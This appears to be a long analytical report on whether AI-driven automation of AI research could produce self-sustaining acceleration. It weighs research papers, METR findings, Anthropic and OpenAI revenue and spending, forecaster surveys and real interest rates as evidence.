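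The best reply is that researchers found methods suited to large models because their employers were building large models. If chips became scarce, researchers and their AI systems would look for methods that get more from small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on how much those methods would achieve.

Data could also run short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage in mathematics and coding, and AI research should benefit too, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training gets faster. Biology is harder because many results have to come from a laboratory or a clinical trial.

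Some gains from data may also be impossible to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering poor text out of the training data gives a one-time boost, whereas AI could keep helping to design new problems for models to practise on.

### Judgement and easy gains

People still do much of the work. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues quote, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By Amdahl's law, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if AI completed that 26% instantly, and at most ten times as fast if the share were 90%. In Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the effect on research likewise depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

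The remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, and Anthropic's models have been weak at improving on good human decisions about what to try next. The number of automated researchers is less likely to be a constraint. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million of them, if expert-level systems existed and cost no more to run than today's models. But millions of competent researchers with poor judgement might mostly propose experiments that aren't worth running.

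AI may also use up the easy discoveries quickly. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly and cheaply, but adding more robots of the same height yields very little extra fruit.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of this at METR, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents were cheaper at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The result came from a single run, and people had already optimised NanoGPT heavily. Still, it is a reason for caution about Recursive's records on NanoGPT Speedrun, which may be better evidence about easy improvements than hard ones.

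A better model may be able to make discoveries that earlier models couldn't, so each new generation might bring another burst of them. But progress would keep accelerating only if each burst contributed more to the next model than the previous burst did. If the bursts stay the same size, companies get useful improvements but not self-sustaining acceleration.

### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

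To improve its own training, an AI only needs to be good at writing code, running experiments and optimising whatever it can measure. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked skills than in broadly useful ones.

A narrow acceleration would still matter, particularly for software and mathematics. Broad skills would accelerate too only if better methods kept improving them at a similar rate. The link between better methods and broad skills could weaken if the remaining problems required data that can only be collected in the outside world. It could also strengthen suddenly if, for instance, an AI looking only for higher benchmark scores discovered how to learn a new job from a few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

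Even a real acceleration may be short. Suppose a training run splits its computation equally between two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient. A further tenfold improvement raises this only to 1.98 times, and no improvement to that process alone can bring it to 2. An observer could easily mistake the early gains for the start of an intelligence explosion.

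Genewein and colleagues expect some such limit eventually. In the real world, growth that feeds on itself usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply before it flattens, but nobody knows where progress in AI research would start to flatten. A temporary spurt could still multiply capabilities several times over.

### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, sound more urgent, writing that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". But they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this claim, so the two papers contain only one estimate.

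Chan and colleagues also consider what would happen once AI does all of the research. Progress would then accelerate if the return to research were above 1, and they cite historical estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. At the average of these estimates, the efficiency of methods would first double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

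That calculation ignores limits on compute and data, and the uncertainty is large. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends well below 1. The historical estimates also come from a period when companies were adding chips as well as researchers, so they probably count some of the gains from chips as gains from researchers. If labour accounts for only 55% of research effort and the supply of chips stays fixed, the average return falls from about 1.4 to 0.76. Each doubling would then take 18% longer than the last. Full automation could still bring a large jump in speed, but progress would gradually slow afterwards.

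In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold using a different method. His *recursive reproduction number* resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, and below 1, its effects die away. He calculates it by multiplying the boost that better AI could give to research by the share of that boost that remains after testing, review and training, then dividing by the rate at which research gets harder.

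For example, a boost of 3, a surviving share of 50% and a difficulty of 2 give a reproduction number of 0.75. If the company improves its review process so that 80% survives, the number rises to 1.2, and the company crosses the threshold without building a more capable AI model. In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff can speed up progress without changing the number, so rapid progress is weak evidence that a company has crossed the threshold.

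A company whose reproduction number has passed 1 may show little sign of it. If improvements take six months to lead to better research, a reproduction number of 1.2 makes a small advantage grow by at most 44% a year, which an outsider would struggle to distinguish from ordinary progress. Burtsev also shows that the number can fall back below 1 as a line of research runs out of discoveries, and rise again after a breakthrough.

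An industry can cross the threshold even if no single company has. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each picks up improvements from the other worth 0.4. Together they reach 1.1. Progress would accelerate at both, but neither could keep the benefit to itself, which is bad for an investor who is paying for a lasting lead. Burtsev chose his parameters to illustrate these possibilities and did not estimate them from data, so his model can't be used to tell whether the industry has crossed the threshold.

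### What METR's finding changes

METR's November assessment is better evidence than a staff poll of how much research effort rises with each point that models gain. Its central figures imply that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If better methods account for 56% of progress and AI's whole effect came through them, methods were improving 2.25 times as fast as they would have without AI. If that speed rises in proportion to research effort, effort must also have risen 2.25-fold, or 5% a point over 16 points. If effort has to quadruple to double the speed, it must have risen about fivefold, or 10% a point. Both figures are below 15%, and Anthropic's models had probably gained more than 16 points by then, which would lower them further.

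The finding also makes the return to research harder to estimate. Dividing the growth of methods by the growth of effort gives the correct return only when progress is steady, and METR found that it wasn't. Doubling the estimate because progress has doubled would overstate the return, since some of the extra progress came from effort that AI added.

The threshold doesn't move, but a loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still double the pace of progress. At a strength of 0.56, every 1% improvement from hiring or new chips eventually grows to about 2.3%. If staff and chips kept growing at their old rates, methods would in time improve 2.3 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's central figures for AI's effect. The match is partly luck, because the new pace would take time to arrive and larger training runs would add to it, but it shows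 that METR's result doesn't require a loop strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is a good reason to expect Anthropic's progress to keep speeding up for now. It is weaker evidence that the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic will probably keep adding people and chips, which could also speed up progress. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where a narrow acceleration would appear first.

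A company could test the loop more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, with AI agents replacing some of the human labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would make almost no difference, a start-up that promises millions of AI researchers will also need to explain how it will get enough chips.

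## What do revenue and spending show?

Revenue shows whether customers find AI useful enough to pay for, but not whether AI is improving itself. An AI that excels at AI research may have nothing to sell, and human researchers can build a product that sells very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached a run-rate of $1 billion in 2023, after it launched ChatGPT. AI could hardly do any research at the time.

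Anthropic and OpenAI have since grown faster than most of their own projections. This is strong evidence that their models have become much more useful, but weak evidence about what is making the models better.

### The latest figures

Anthropic earned $17 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% the quarter before, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If growth held at 47% a quarter for a year, quarterly revenue would still multiply by about 4.7 (1.47⁴).

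OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from documents it gave to investors, which journalists obtained. Dina (2026) collects these figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | About 12 times | Almost 3 times |
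| Operating result | Loss of $0.57 billion | Not published |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Status of the figures | Filed with the regulator, unaudited | Investor documents |

The adjusted results leave out some costs, mainly share-based pay. OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of sales. The adjusted loss was $1.09 per dollar, down from $1.50 the quarter before.

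Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

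Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of how the business is doing. About $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Investors can exchange such notes for shares, so the notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

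In 2025, the latest full year for which there are accounts, Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion. OpenAI's was $13.07 billion, with an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to leaked audited accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Did growth speed up?

You and Bye combined the run-rates of the two companies and found that growth had increased every year:

| Period | Combined growth |
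|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 times |
| 2025 | 4.7 times |
| January to August 2026, annualised | 7.5 times |

Part of this increase comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Todd pointed out in the spring that Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share does, even if neither company speeds up. Epoch AI had measured long-run growth of about 10 times a year at Anthropic and 3.4 times at OpenAI. If the companies had started 2025 with revenue run-rates of $1 billion and $5.5 billion and grown at those rates, their combined run-rate would have grown 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.7-fold in the second.

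The 2026 figure is also a little too high. OpenAI's $40 billion run-rate in August included revenue from Microsoft's cloud customers that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026).

Todd thought the next few months would show whether Anthropic could keep growing as fast once it was the larger company or would slow to OpenAI's rate. In the third quarter the two companies grew at almost the same rate. Their combined earned revenue rose from about $18.3 billion to $27 billion, an annualized growth rate of about 4.8 times, down from about 9.5 times in the second quarter. Growth has returned to roughly its 2025 rate, though from a base more than ten times as large.

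This pattern fits one explanation that You and Bye considered, a temporary burst after coding agents became good enough for everyday work in late 2025. OpenAI had grown similarly, more than tenfold in the year after ChatGPT's release and threefold in the next. One quarter is not enough to be sure, especially when Anthropic was short of computing power and OpenAI was cutting prices.

Revenue also keeps rising for a while after progress stops, because new technology takes years to spread. If every AI laboratory stopped improving its models tomorrow, more companies would still adopt them next year. To judge whether research is accelerating, forecasters should therefore give much more weight to METR's work on capabilities than to a good quarter of sales.

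### What the companies projected

Projections shown to investors have mostly been too low. Reuters reported the first projection in the table below, the New York Times the second, and The Information the third. The three Anthropic projections from 2026 come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei gave his forecast to a journalist, not to investors, in an interview that Fortune (2026) later quoted.

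| Date | Projection | What followed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | OpenAI: $1 billion of revenue in 2024 | About $3.7 billion | Too low |
| September 2024 | OpenAI: $11.6 billion in 2025 | $13.1 billion | Too low |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's most optimistic case: $34.5 billion in 2027 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | Too low |
| December 2025 | Amodei: Anthropic's revenue will probably pass OpenAI's within a year | It did so in the second quarter of 2026 | About right |
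| By June 2026 | Anthropic: $10.9 billion in the second quarter | $11.6 billion | Too low |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic: operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter | $974 million | Too low |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic: run-rate above $50 billion by the end of July | Reportedly $65 billion | Met easily |
| October 2026 | OpenAI: run-rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year | Nearly $50 billion at the end of September | Still open |

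Unlike the financial projections, seven of the twelve capability promises graded earlier proved too high. Incentives may explain part of the difference. A company preparing to sell shares gains from beating its forecasts, so it has a reason to keep them modest. The June projections were also easy to get right because the second quarter was nearly over.

A revenue forecast is also easier to meet than a technical milestone. Anthropic could beat its sales forecast because its coding products sold well, even if its models performed worse than expected in other fields.

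Simple extrapolation predicted OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue better than the companies' own forecasts did. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that both companies expected to grow more slowly that year than their past trends implied. Those trends pointed to Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in the middle of the year, and it did.

The table covers only the two most successful companies of the period, so it is not evidence of how accurate a typical AI start-up's projections are.

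OpenAI has underestimated its spending too. In September 2025 The Information reported that the company expected to use up $115 billion of cash from 2025 to 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously expected. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026), citing Financial Times figures, gives a more recent projection of about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, which raises the annual average from $23 billion to about $56 billion. An investor who trusted the revenue forecasts would have underestimated both sales and how much money the company needed.

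### Four accounting traps

The most common mistake is to treat run-rate as earned revenue. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of about $9 billion but earned only half that during the year. The gap matters when investors compare a company's valuation with its sales. Anthropic's flotation valuation of $1.5 trillion was about 19 times the $80 billion run-rate that Sacra estimates for October, but more than 42 times its revenue over the previous twelve months.

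A run-rate also assumes that recent sales will continue. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from charges for usage, which fall as soon as customers use less. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules, so enforcing those rules could reduce its revenue.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare because the companies can record sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense (gross reporting), while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (net reporting). If the provider keeps $20 and other costs are $60, either company makes a $20 profit,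 but Anthropic reports a 20% margin on $100 of revenue and OpenAI reports a 25% margin on $80.

In September several news outlets reported that OpenAI's run-rate was about $70 billion, although it was nearly $50 billion by OpenAI's own method. Mills traces the higher figure to an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. Dina also relays a different account, in which one investor made the estimate after OpenAI's finance chief said the run-rate had grown 70% in three months. If $70 billion was a fair conversion, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70% to about 20%.

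Revenue can also mislead when a company sells below cost. If a company charges $50 for a service that costs $100 to provide, its sales show that customers value the service at $50 or more, but not that anyone would pay $100. OpenAI's losses don't establish that it is selling below cost, because they include research and the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free. But Dina reports that Bloomberg credited OpenAI's third-quarter jump partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic estimates that its price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

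Low prices can also make revenue understate how useful AI has become. If a company halves its price and customers buy three times as much, revenue rises by only 50%. Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game, partly because competition tends to keep prices below what AI is worth to customers.

Revenue and spending figures can also mislead when suppliers invest in their own customers. Google owns part of Anthropic and has a contract to provide it with at least $121.3 billion of hosting, according to Sacra. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, received close to half of OpenAI's 2025 spending. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, says the big cloud companies are "essentially financing their customer".

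When an AI laboratory spends a cloud company's investment on that company's services, the cloud company's sales rise even if no outside customer buys AI. This doesn't inflate the laboratory's own revenue unless the cloud company also buys the laboratory's models. But a forecaster who counts rising cloud and chip sales as separate evidence of demand may be counting investors' money twice.

### How much revenue would justify $1.5 trillion?

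Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The revenue needed to justify that price follows from a short formula:

*required revenue = valuation × required growth in value ÷ (price-to-profit ratio × profit margin)*

If buyers want a return of 12% a year for seven years, their shares must become 1.12⁷ = 2.21 times as valuable. If Anthropic issues no more shares and, by late 2033, keeps 25% of revenue as profit after tax and trades at 25 times that profit, it would then need revenue of $1.5 trillion × 2.21 ÷ (25 × 0.25), or about $530 billion a year.

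| Change to the assumptions | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $530 billion | 47% |
| New shares leave today's holders with 80% of the company | $660 billion | 52% |
| Profit margin of 15% | $880 billion | 58% |
| Five years instead of seven | $420 billion | 64% |

The growth rates start from the $35 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned in the twelve months to September 2026. In the original case, revenue has to grow by 47% a year for seven years, and it grew by that much in the third quarter alone. Rolfes cites projected revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. If Anthropic reaches that, it would need to grow by 22% a year for the remaining five years.

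Revenue of $530 billion would fall between Alphabet's and Amazon's revenue in 2025. Anthropic could reach it with very useful models that human researchers kept improving, so the share price does not depend on RSI. Profit may be harder to achieve than revenue. Rolfes estimates Anthropic's margin at 44% and thinks it has to reach 70%. These appear to be gross margins, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

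Anthropic's spending commitments imply a similar target. They had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, mostly for computing and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and another $381 billion by the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. At that ratio, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in the first year and about $200 billion a year after that.

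The second figure is close to the projection that Rolfes cites, so the contracts make sense if the projection is right but leave little margin for error if it is too high. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by the end of September. The total bill could also be larger, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments that the stated total did not include at that time.

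### Does heavy spending reveal what insiders believe?

A commitment of $900 billion looks like a costly signal. If Anthropic's leaders privately expected AI to stop improving, signing such contracts would risk ruining the company. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic cannot cancel most of the $518 billion of computing described in an earlier draft of its prospectus. Amodei had sounded cautious about spending in December 2025, when he said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. His later willingness to sign suggests that he became more confident, at least about demand.

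Some spending commitments bind a company to much less than the headline total. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe about $3.75 billion for those 90 days, or 8% of the total.

Anthropic also couldn't pay the whole $900 billion in commitments if its business failed. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. Even with the $81 billion from its share sale, that covers about a quarter of the total. Its suppliers would bear much of the loss, so the contracts partly reflect what Google and the other suppliers believe.

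Competition could also explain the spending. Suppose leading the AI market is worth $1 trillion to a company, and winning might require an extra $100 billion of computing power. The purchase is worthwhile if the extra computing power has more than a 10% chance of deciding the outcome. A company that puts this chance at 15% will make the same purchase as one that puts it at 90%, so outsiders can infer only that both think it is above 10%. If every competitor reasons this way, they may all spend the money without gaining on one another.

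Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals without RSI, which supports this explanation. Mowshowitz also concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A company in that position has to buy chips even if its leaders have serious doubts about RSI.

The purpose of the spending helps to separate the two explanations. Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive computing power at short notice, in a quarter when its revenue grew by almost half. It probably needed much of this to serve existing customers, whether or not it believed in self-improvement. OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned, so it was betting much more heavily on future growth, but that growth could come from selling ordinary AI products to a larger market. Buying far more chips for research than sales could support, while competitors were cutting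 back, would be better evidence of belief in RSI.

Heavy spending is therefore stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Suppose a company would have an 85% chance of signing contracts this large if its leaders expected demand for AI to keep growing fast, and a 20% chance if they didn't. Signing would then have a likelihood ratio of about 4 for the claim that they expect such growth. If they do expect it, the chance of signing might be 90% if they also thought AI would soon build its own successor and 75% if they didn't, which gives a ratio of only 1.2 for that belief.

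## What do independent forecasters and financial markets expect?

Independent forecasters give lower odds of a dramatic change in AI research by 2029 than Jack Clark of Anthropic does, but much of the gap is because he and they answered different questions. Bond prices are compatible with either a modest chance of drastic change within ten years or no chance at all. Every forecast below predates METR's finding in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

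### Forecasts that are still open

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a "likely chance (60%+)" to "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028, meaning a system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". That week he also told Axios that by then people would more likely than not be able to tell an AI "Make a better version of yourself" and leave it to do so. The written forecast is easier to satisfy, because an AI could become plausibly capable of building its successor before any company lets it try.

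Clark doesn't expect this in 2026, though he thinks a small model could train its successor within a year or two. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gives a 30% chance by 2027. If that means by the end of 2027, his two figures imply a chance of about 43% in 2028 if it hasn't happened before then.

Clark argues that AI research is mostly engineering, in which people enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. AI has improved quickly at this kind of work. On a test of reproducing published results, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. AI was weaker at improving small language models through further training, where it scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers. Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it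 may not need to. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has a large stake in being believed, though anyone can check most of his evidence.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

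Tripling the pace takes far more than three times the annual growth, because growth compounds. If effective compute grew tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024 (about fourfold from training compute and 2.5-fold from better methods), it grew a millionfold in six years. Matching that in two years would take 1,000-fold growth a year, while doubling the pace would take 100-fold. The last two-year period that ends before 2029 starts around New Year 2027, so slow growth in 2027 would require even faster growth in 2028.

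METR also asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the specialists' barely changed, to 20.5%, so such a result would remove most of their disagreement about acceleration. They would still disagree about the consequences, since the specialists' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. There were only 18 participants, so replacing a few of them could have changed any of these medians.

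The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger, with 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields who make new forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Most of these forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies have warned about.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views on AGI from April and May. To count as AGI, a system on the market has to outperform a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters'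 median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The exact question was whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so the answers also depend on how each panelist expects the others to judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute had to correct its account of an earlier question of this type.

The panel has underestimated progress on specific tests. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a larger miss from late 2025. Experts expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the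 survey. But the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

These misses are a good reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, but by a smaller proportion, because AI can master a test long before it can do a whole job.

### Which forecasts ask the same question?

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, Anthropic co-founder | AI that could build its successor without people | End of 2028 | At least 60% |
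| METR pilot, AI forecasting specialists | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | Before 2029 | 20% |
| METR pilot, superforecasters | The same | Before 2029 | 8% |
| LEAP experts, some from the AI industry | Software tasks of eight hours with 80% success | 2030 | 50% |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2028 | 50% |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | About 40% |

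One person could hold both Clark's view and the METR participants' view about 2028, though they seem to disagree sharply. Suppose someone accepts Clark's 60% chance of an AI that builds its successor, and gives the pace a 25% chance of tripling in time with such an AI and a 5% chance without it. The overall chance of a tripling is then 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%, close to the specialists' median. An AI that builds its successor late in 2028 would satisfy Clark's forecast but leave no time for two years of faster growth.

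Clark's forecast matches the fourth of the six claims set out at the start, that AI builds its own successor without people, but it includes no condition on cost. Cunningham and colleagues define *R&D automatability* as the point when AI can improve technology at least as well as human researchers for the same money. An AI that built its successor at ten times the cost of a human team would satisfy Clark's forecast but fall well short of R&D automatability.

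METR's question is closest to the third claim, faster AI progress overall, but a company could also speed up effective compute growth by buying more chips. The AGI question matches none of the six claims. Nobody in the table gave a probability for self-sustaining acceleration, so none of these figures can be used as one.

### Laboratory staff and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

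Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and eventually runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. They disagreed much more about how soon it would happen and whether progress would then explode. Eleven said computing power might be a limit, and fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, which many expected to be harder for AI.

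Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had seen firsthand how earlier objections failed. One academic described scepticism as part of academic culture, and another said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot. Some participants suggested that believers in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and that the companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors. These explanations could all be true, so the split doesn't show which group is right.

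The interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how many hold each one. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but 86% did not take part, and they found many of the participants through papers on self-improvement or recommendations. They also defined automated research loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Someone could expect AI to do that and still doubt that it will ever build its successor alone.

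Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such systems, half expected them to stay internal and a fifth expected a public release. If the systems do stay internal, outside forecasters will have less evidence as research becomes more automated.

### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that expecting either very rapid growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be either ten times richer or dead in a decade have little reason to save today. If many people held either belief, savings would become scarce and borrowers would have to pay higher interest.

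Economists call the simplest version of this relationship the Ramsey rule:

*real rate = impatience + curvature × growth*

Impatience is the return people want just for waiting, and a risk of extinction raises it. Curvature measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1% and curvature at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put curvature between 0.5 and 5, so the rate under 30% growth could be anywhere from 16% to 151%, and even 16% would be easy to notice.

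The formula assumes that people are certain about future growth. If they think rapid growth is merely possible, the effect is much smaller. In this example, growth is 1% a year for five years and then either stays there or jumps to 30% for the next five:

| Chance of the jump to 30% growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 15.7% |

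Even a risk of extinction would have a limited effect on interest rates if people thought it was small. If they put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, a ten-year bond would still have a 90% chance of paying someone alive to spend the money, so its price would fall by only 10%. That would add about 1.1 percentage points to its yearly rate.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) first published the argument online, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper tested the underlying theory using forecasts from 89 countries and bonds whose payments rise with inflation. It found that real rates were higher where and when people expected faster growth.

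### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen considerably since then. The US government's ten-year real yield rose from 1.94% in January 2026 (Convextrade, *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026) to 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year real yield reached 2.973% at an August auction, the highest in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

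The increase in the ten-year yield has more ordinary explanations than expectations about AI. Tipswatch mostly blames an inflation shock, and Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) reports that investors expected the American and European central banks to raise rates in December. If expectations about AI had caused the whole increase, the assumptions in the table would imply that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of explosive growth by about 13 percentage points.

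*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that inflation alone doesn't explain the rise in ten-year yields between February and September, because most of it was in real yields, which exclude expected inflation. But central banks can also raise real rates in response to inflation. AI companies might also have pushed rates up by borrowing to build data centres, even if no lender expected explosive growth. With the same impatience and curvature, the Ramsey rule implies that a real rate of 2.91% corresponds to expected growth of an unremarkable 1.9% a year.

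### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tried to separate the effect of AI from other influences by examining bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. If the releases didn't matter to bond investors, yields should have moved no differently around them than around other dates.

Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was larger than chance would readily explain. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news about AI progress if forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for AGI earlier. Yields fell mainly around those releases.

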